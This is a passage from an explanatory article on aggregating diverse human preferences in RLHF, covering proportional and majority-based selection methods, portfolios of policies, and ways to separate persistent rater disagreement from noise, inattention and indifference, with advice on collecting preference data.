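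Standard RLHF satisfies the first two but not the other two. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, the trained model always picks A when nothing limits its drift from the starting model. Choosing a person at random and giving their favourite would satisfy all four, but this requires knowing what share of people has each option as their favourite, which pairwise answers don't reveal.

The guaranteed fraction is one divided by the sum of the limits, so a developer can calculate it from the comparisons. In the six-chatbot example, the limit is 60% for a and 40% for each of the others, so the guarantee is 38%. The method picks a 23% of the time and each of the others 15%. If the population consists of the two opposed camps, it picks a chatbot that is nobody's favourite 62% of the time.

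Suppose 30% of people rank three options A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Standard RLHF picks A, which has the highest Borda count. But if the people who rank B first manipulate the result by claiming to prefer C to A, B wins every time. Under the proportional method, the same false answers raise B's probability only from 36% to 45%, which is the share of people who rank B first. In general, a group with share w can't get its favourite chosen with probability above (1 + w)/2.

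### Trading proportionality for majority support

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in a majority vote. No method can always pick it and also give every option a positive fraction of its share of fans. With two options and a 60/40 split, for instance, always picking the winner leaves the other 40% with nothing. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a compromise:

probability of option i ∝ uᵢ × exp(βuᵢ)

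Here uᵢ is the option's limit, and β (different from the β for outliers) controls how strongly the method favours options with high limits. At β = 0, this is the proportional method. As β grows, the probability of choosing the Condorcet winner, if there is one, approaches 100%. In the manipulation example with honest answers, A is the Condorcet winner. Its probability rises from 44% at β = 0 to 76% at β = 10, while C's falls from 20% to 2%.

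In the test with 20 films, raising β increased the win rate to the level of standard RLHF, but the guarantee to each film's fans disappeared. When one group misreported its preferences, the probability of its favourite rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the compromise with β at 1.

The results were less convincing for language models. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 simulated choices between colours. With β at zero, their method beat the original model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO. It chose the most underrepresented colour only 9% as often as that colour's share of fans warranted, although DPO almost never chose some colours.

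They also trained the model on replies written for two groups that made up 80% and 20% of a population. The theory predicts exact proportionality when there are only two options. But when the groups differed in expertise, one group's kind of reply appeared only 14% as often as its share warranted, barely better than DPO's 13%. When they differed in whether they liked a friendly style, the figure was 50%, compared with DPO's 38%. Kim and colleagues say that using GPT-4.1 to classify the replies added noise, which made the trade-off between proportionality and win rate harder to see. Misclassified replies could also explain some of the shortfall from exact proportionality, as could the difficulty of training a chatbot to match a target distribution.

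### What each aim requires

The right choice depends on the developer's aim. If each quality a person wants, in length or tone, adds 1 to their utility, the two-camp and three-group populations give identical pairwise answers. For most aims, though, the right choice differs between the two populations.

| Aim | What the developer needs to know | Choice with two camps | Choice with three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
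| Highest average utility | The average size of people's utility gaps, on a common scale | Short, warm | Short, warm |
| Best for the worst-off type | Each type's utilities, but not its size | Short, neutral or detailed, warm | Short, warm |
| Proportional to favourites | The share of people who like each style best | 60% short, warm; 40% detailed, neutral | 20% short, warm; 40% short, neutral; 40% detailed, warm |
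| Best two versions | Which tastes go together, and how common each combination is | Short, warm and detailed, neutral | Short, neutral and detailed, warm |

The average is the same in both populations because it depends on how many people want each quality, not on who wants both. Win rates are enough to find the average here only because everyone's preferences are equally strong. In the 80/20 population, win rates pointed to the wrong reply. A developer who accepts a voting rule instead of average utility needs less information. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) lists Borda count and three other common rules that need only the pairwise results.

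*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) aims to help the worst-off type. The researchers trained a model on film reviews for a majority who wanted positive sentiment and a minority who wanted concise text. With a single reward model, the output became very positive but ignored concision. They prove that the minimum loss to a group grows as its preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks. They instead estimate each type's reward function by expectation-maximisation, then maximise the lowest utility. This doesn't require the types' sizes, but it does require the right types and utility levels that can be compared across them (minimising the largest regret requires only comparable differences). A developer who mistook the three groups for two camps would give up the short, warm style for no reason.

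A mistake about the groups also loses a lot of utility when choosing two versions. If the population has three groups, releasing the pair meant for two camps gives an average utility of 1.2, no higher than releasing the short, warm version alone, while the pair suited to three groups would give 1.8.

One way to avoid this is to offer enough policies for every possible taste. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed list of reward functions, such as helpfulness and conciseness, and assumes that each person wants some weighted average of them. Its method, PALM, builds a portfolio that contains a nearly optimal policy for every set of weights, so the developer doesn't need to know how common each set is. PALM trains new policies only where the existing ones might not be good enough, then removes redundant ones. The portfolio's guaranteed maximum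 size rises steeply with the number of reward functions. With the two error settings at 0.1 and 0.01, it is about 560 policies for two functions and 230,000 for three, though PALM may need far fewer.

The developer still has to decide which reward functions to include. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) try to learn them from anonymous comparisons of simulated driving and robot movements. They represent each movement as a vector, subtract the rejected movement's vector from the preferred one's, and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. A new user's answers to a few questions then set that person's weights on the directions.

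However, swapping the winner and loser reverses a difference without changing how far it extends in any direction. The answers affect the components only through the average difference, which the analysis normally subtracts first. The components therefore mostly describe how the movements vary, rather than how people's preferences vary. The method can still personalise well if the components happen to cover what people care about, because the new user's own answers supply the information about that user's preferences.

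If the developer can offer only a few options, it matters which combinations of tastes are common. Haghtalab and colleagues call a set of k chatbots locally stable if no chatbot outside it is preferred to all k by more than 1/k of people. In the population with two opposed camps, the top three are not locally stable because 40% of people, more than a third, prefer f to all of them. Checking whether one person prefers a given chatbot to all k can take k comparisons, and their proposed method needs k from each person, up to constant and logarithmic factors. It also chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers, so the platform has to know that it is still asking the same person.

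The method's general guarantee is weak. For a set of k chatbots, up to about 16/k of people may prefer some chatbot outside the set, so the guarantee is empty when k is 16 or less. The method did much better in simulations with 20 chatbots and preferences based on Arena votes. The Bradley-Terry ranking's top five failed the stability test at two of the three levels of diversity, while the new rankings passed for every k. But the simulated groups were based on categories of prompts, so the test shows how the method handles differences between tasks, and real users may differ in other ways.

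## Telling real disagreement from rater noise

When half of a company's raters choose reply A over reply B, methods that match reward functions to vote shares treat the split as a sign that the raters want different things. But the vote can also split because raters' answers vary from day to day, because they click without reading, or because they have no preference but have to pick a reply.

| Why the vote splits evenly | Change their answer when asked again | Would choose "no preference" | Pick A after careful reading |
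|---|---|---|---|
| Half always want A, half always want B | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Everyone's taste varies from day to day | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Everyone would want A, but nobody reads the replies | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% | – |

The table assumes that people who don't read the replies click on one at random. Releasing two versions of the chatbot would help if half the people always want A and half always want B. If people would want A but don't read the replies, everyone should get A. If nobody has a preference, either reply will do.

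### What repeats and ties reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which of these explanations a developer can rule out. They score an answer as +1 for A, −1 for B, and 0 for anything else, such as a tie, a refusal or "I can't decide". They then define three quantities for each question:

- μ is the average answer across the population.
- τ, persistent disagreement, is the variance of people's own average answers. It is zero if everyone has the same tendencies, however random their answers are.
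- α is the share of answers that would be 0 if the form allowed it.

When the form forces a choice, they assume that anyone who would have answered 0 flips a fair coin. Anonymous forced choices then reveal μ, because A's share of the vote is (1 + μ)/2, but they leave the other two quantities open. Any values of τ and α fit the same vote as long as

α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Suppose 60% of people choose A, so μ is 0.2. If each person picks A six times out of ten, τ is zero. If 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B, τ is 0.96. If instead 20% of people want A and the other 80% have no preference, α is 0.8 and τ is 0.16. More ties limit how much people can disagree, because the average answer of someone who is often undecided must be close to zero.

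Asking the same person twice identifies τ, which is the covariance between the two answers, as in the earlier calculation of how much people's choice probabilities vary. Saravanan and colleagues also put it in terms of disagreement rates:

τ = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves)

If two raters disagree 40% of the time and a rater asked the same question twice changes their answer 15% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.5. Without the repeated questions, τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Lasting differences between raters account for 25 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, and variation in each person's own answers accounts for the other 15.

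Repeated questions also put an upper bound on the share of hidden ties. People who have no preference and answer at random change their answer half the time, so if they accounted for all of the 15% of answers that changed, random answers would make up 30% of the total. The true share could be anywhere from 0 to 30%. A "no preference" button measures this share directly, and a developer who has both repeats and the button can estimate all three quantities.

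The coin-flip assumption fails if undecided people always pick the reply on the left and A is always on the left, because they will then look like consistent supporters of A. A developer can prevent this by randomising the order every time, including on repeats. The developer can also test the assumption by giving the "no preference" button to only half of the raters. Suppose 50% of that half choose A, 30% choose B and 20% press the button. If undecided people split evenly, A should get 60% of the vote among raters who don't have the button.

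Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data generated from their own model. They simulated questions that called for averaging out noise, personalising, or asking for more information, and gave all three kinds the same forced-choice votes. A rule based on anonymous votes did little better than chance at telling them apart. Repeats identified the questions with persistent disagreement, and ties identified those where many people had no preference, but reliably sorting all three kinds required both.

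Guaranteeing the right decision on a single question with 95% confidence, when τ and α are each at least 0.1 from the cut-offs, requires about 61,000 single answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with a tie option. These bounds are conservative, but no developer will collect thousands of answers about every pair of replies. Estimating the average τ over many questions requires much less data. The average shows whether a dataset contains much lasting disagreement, but not which questions cause it.

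Even a large τ may reflect different readings of the instructions rather than different values. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will answer consistently. Their disagreement will then count as persistent, even though clearer instructions might remove it.

### How often people change their answers

Developers measure disagreement between raters more often than changes in a single rater's answers. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them disagreed about 29% of the time. That rate alone is consistent with any average τ from 0 to 0.57.

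The paper treats the experts' 71% agreement as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on their answers. But if 80% of people choose A, two random people agree only 68% of the time, while a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time. Whether a model could do better than that depends on why people disagree. If the same 20% of people always prefer B, a model with personal weights could in principle predict every answer, but if everyone picks B at random one time in five, 80% is the limit.

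In studies that repeat questions, people change their answers fairly often. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of cases, and in only 59% of cases when they had first called it "slightly better". Some of the changed judgments may have moved to "about the same" rather than to the other reply. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people repeated 71% of their choices between options they found almost equally attractive. Its review of earlier work describes reversal rates of up to a third as common.

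The most detailed evidence comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), in which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them and how many years of life they would gain. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features each time to make the repeats harder to recognise.

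On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient, and less consistent when there were more trade-offs. The formula for τ uses the chance that two answers differ, so these rates have to be converted first. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will, if asked the same question twice, give two different answers 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

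Some of the changes followed a pattern. People whose answers were consistent tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, which Keswani and colleagues suggest could reflect either fatigue or a clearer view of what mattered to them. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Personal models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people with inconsistent answers and shifting weights than for people who were stable in both respects. If someone changes their mind for good between two sessions, the formula for τ counts that change as noise.

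Longer gaps between repeats allow more time for such changes, but shorter gaps make it easier to remember the first answer. As with the earlier covariance calculation, remembered answers make people look more divided than they are. Suppose raters who don't remember their first answer change it 30% of the time. If half of the raters repeat their first answer from memory, the developer will see a change rate of 15% and estimate τ as 0.5 instead of 0.2.

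Survey researchers also worry that memory can make a question look more reliable than it is, as Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) note in their study of how well people recalled their survey answers after four months. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (2020) found little earlier evidence on how large this effect is within a single survey.

### How quality filters remove minorities

Many developers try to reduce noise by giving less weight to careless raters. The difficulty is to tell carelessness from an unusual preference. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study chatbot users who occasionally see two replies and click on the one they prefer. In their model, a user picks the reply from model A with probability

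½ + η × (μ − ½)

where μ is now the chance that a fully attentive person picks A, and η measures the user's attention from 0 (clicking at random) to 1. A 60% vote for A fits attentive people who each prefer A 60% of the time, with μ = 0.6 and η = 1. It fits equally well if everybody would prefer A but only 20% of people pay attention, with μ = 1 and η = 0.2.

Cai and Li resolve this by pairing a strong language model with a weaker one. They assume that μ is the same for every user and that the developer can estimate it from a few dozen expert judgements. An expectation-maximisation algorithm then estimates how attention varies across users and how attentive each one is. In tests with 400 simulated users who each gave 50 answers, keeping only the 80% who seemed most attentive raised a trained chatbot's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points. Filtering had no effect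 when both replies came from the same model, because an attentive user was as likely as a careless one to pick either reply.

With a shared μ above one half, the method ranks users by how often they choose the strong model's reply, so someone who consistently prefers the weak model's replies, perhaps because they are shorter, seems even less attentive than someone who clicks at random. Suppose 80% of users pick the strong model 90% of the time, 10% read just as carefully but pick it only 10% of the time, and 10% click at random. Attentive users pick the strong model 81% of the time overall, and the unfiltered vote is already close at 78%. Keeping the top 80% of users removes all the dissenters and the careless users, which raises the vote to 90%. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because a single reward model supplied every attentive user's preferences.

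Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found similar effects in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two real datasets that recorded which people had failed quality checks. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 online workers answered 16 questions about their jobs, and 40 were spammers. The researchers ranked people with three common methods and removed those at the bottom. All three methods treat departures from a single right answer or from other people's answers as a sign of poor quality.

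The filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of people. When they removed more, they increasingly removed people who disagreed with the others, and the average answers moved away from those of the genuine raters. On the survey of workers, no filter classified people more accurately than treating everyone as genuine. Most spammers gave answers that looked like anybody else's. Those who stood out mostly repeated the same answer, but the filters were better at catching people who answered at random. A spammer who always gives the most popular answer can agree with other people more often than an honest dissenter.

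In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one who agreed less with the other five than those five agreed among themselves. That person may have been careless or wanted something different, but agreement rates can't show which.

Filtering people by how often they agree with themselves would keep dissenters with firm views, but it would tend to remove people with mild preferences. Suppose half of a population prefers A by 0.5 units of utility and the other half prefers B by 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's supporters give the same answer 53% of the time when asked the same question twice, and B's supporters do so 96% of the time. A strict filter would keep only B's supporters, and A's share of the vote would fall from 32% to 2%.

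Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show that filtering for consistency can change the results from a real dataset. They found that when one person rated very similar content twice on a scale from 0 to 100, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of two descriptions of how to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

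In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters rated harm 13 points lower on average. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of the inconsistent ratings don't reflect real preferences, because people invent an answer on the spot or never had a view. Part of the pattern may also come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour people who find most things harmful. Ratings can also move by 15 points without changing which of two replies a person prefers, so these rates may overstate the problem for pairwise comparisons. The study leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

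### Differences that raters don't notice

A careful rater can also miss something. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the replies are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one reply over another are

default tendency + attention × true difference in value

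where the default tendency covers habits such as favouring the longer reply. Suppose there is no such tendency. If two replies differ in value by 0.1 and raters' attention is 1, the better reply wins 52.5% of the time. It also wins 52.5% of the time if the replies differ by 2 but attention is only 0.05, perhaps because one of them contains an error that takes an hour to find.

Comparisons alone can't separate the three terms, however many people answer. Repeating the question doesn't help either, because raters who missed the error once will probably miss it again. Also, when attention halves, a developer needs about four times as many answers to find out which reply is better.

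Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose that, after careful reading, everyone would rank reply A first, B second and C third. A's advantages are subtle, so it beats each of the others only 60% of the time, while B is obviously better than C and beats it 88% of the time. The better reply in each pair wins most of the time, but a pooled Bradley-Terry model puts B first because B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%. This is the Borda ranking again, but here it is wrong even though everyone agrees on which replies are better.

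Win rates like these break the rule that odds multiply across linked comparisons, so Xing looked for violations in Chatbot Arena votes. The test used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots, excluding ties, which made up 31% of the full dataset. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds didn't fit any single set of scores, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise would produce on average (p = 0.008). This is evidence against a single score for each chatbot, although such scores still fit most of the variation. Limited attention could explain the violations, but Xing notes that combining different people and prompts can have the same effect.

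A developer could look for hidden differences by giving some raters more time, a fact-checking tool or an expert's notes, and checking whether the vote changes. How people read may also give some warning of disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters who went back and forth between two replies at least twice disagreed with other raters more often, while those who reread the text agreed more often. Difficult pairs may cause both the hesitation and the disagreement, so slow or hesitant raters aren't necessarily poor ones.

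### Ties and people who are torn

When raters can choose a tie, much of their disagreement is about whether either reply is better. Among the five people whose answers *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* kept, 63% of disagreements were between someone who chose a tie and someone who preferred one reply. When both preferred one, they usually preferred the same one. Without a tie option, some of those ties would have become votes for the less popular reply, and the five would have looked more opposed than they were.

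Throwing the ties away causes a different error, because it makes the preferred model's lead look larger than it is. Suppose 44% of people prefer A, 36% prefer B and 20% choose a tie. A leads by 8 points among everyone but by 10 points among those who picked a side. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties are most common between closely matched models, with a median rate of 21% for the closest pairs.

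Someone may also be unable to choose because both options matter a great deal. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) analysed 20 interviews in which people talked through three decisions about who should get a kidney. Eighteen of the 20 showed signs of indecision at least once, such as arguing back and forth or saying the choice was difficult, and eight did so on at least two decisions. One interviewee said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A forced choice records this person's answer the same way it records the answer of someone who doesn't care.

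Flanigan and Si simulated people who weighed five features and were sometimes torn or indifferent. When forced to choose, these people flipped a coin, followed their most important feature, or favoured the patient most like themselves. The learning method assumed ordinary Bradley-Terry noise.

| How people resolved their indecision | Average loss in the learned rule's decisions | Worst loss on any decision |
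|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favoured the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss is a share of the difference in value between the best and worst available choices. Forcing a choice did little harm on typical decisions but could do a lot of harm on unusual ones.

Letting the simulated people say "undecided" also sped up learning, because it showed that their reasons for each option were nearly balanced or that neither option mattered much. With a moderate amount of indecision, the method estimated their weights accurately after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 for forced choices, even when the method correctly modeled how people made those choices. Discarding the undecided answers raised the error to 0.34. Having people specify whether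 they were torn or indifferent made almost no difference to the speed of learning, so a single "undecided" button may be enough.

These gains assume that people report indecision honestly and that the method chooses each question based on earlier answers. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might press "undecided" to avoid the effort of choosing.

They also prove that some priorities can't be learned from any set of separate comparisons. Suppose someone mainly wants a rule to share kidneys fairly between two groups but has a slight preference for one of them. What fairness requires in one case depends on who received kidneys in the others. When the person judges each case separately, their answers may show only the slight preference, and a model fitted to those answers would give the preferred group every kidney. Repeating questions or letting people choose a tie won't fix this, but asking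 them directly about the overall pattern might.

### Collecting better data

The most useful change, and one of the easiest, is to assign each person a random code and store it with their answers. This shows the developer which answers came from the same person without storing a name. With the codes, which usually can't be added later, the developer can check raters' consistency, estimate how much people differ, and fit rater types or personal weights.

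Codes don't make people anonymous, though. Someone's answers to questions about politics, health or religion form a profile, and people who write their own prompts may reveal who they are. A developer can reduce the risk by using new codes for each study, storing them separately from payment records and deleting them afterwards. To estimate τ, it needs to keep only counts of how often people agreed with each other and with themselves. A developer that uses personal weights has to keep the link for as long as it personalises replies, so it needs a stronger justification and the person's consent.

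Raters also need to judge some of the same pairs, because otherwise nobody can measure how often two people disagree about the same one. Suppose the company can afford 10,000 answers. It could show 4,500 pairs to two people each and use the remaining 1,000 answers for repeats. With the disagreement rates of 40% and 15% from the earlier example, it would estimate the average τ of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.03, provided that no rater supplies too many of the answers. The main drawback is that the reward model would learn from 4,500 different pairs instead of 10,000. A company that already has a large dataset could collect the overlapping and repeated answers as a small separate sample. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest repeating only a small subset to limit the cost.

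*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) offers a useful model for designing the repeats, although its raters judged how similar two responses were rather than which they preferred. They rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in the opposite order, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. They also rated some pairs of identical responses as an attention check. In a preference study, an attentive rater should call identical responses a tie, whatever their tastes. Failing checks of this kind is a safer reason to exclude someone than disagreeing with the majority.

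The form should offer "no preference" and preferably a separate "both are unacceptable" option, since the developer would need to respond differently to each. If the company worries that raters will choose these options to save effort, it can offer them to a random half of the raters and compare how long the two halves take.

None of this helps if the raters differ from the people who will use the chatbot. Asking for repeats can make that problem worse, because many people don't come back. Keswani and colleagues began with 1,410 people. Of the 1,227 who passed every attention check, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five. The company should compare the first answers of people who return with those of people who drop out, and keep the number of sessions small.

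Ideally, a developer would recruit raters from each age group in proportion to its share of users. If people over 55 make up 40% of users but only 10% of raters, the developer can instead give each older rater's answers six times the weight of anyone else's. That corrects the balance of ages, but the results then depend heavily on a few people, who may not be typical of other users their age.
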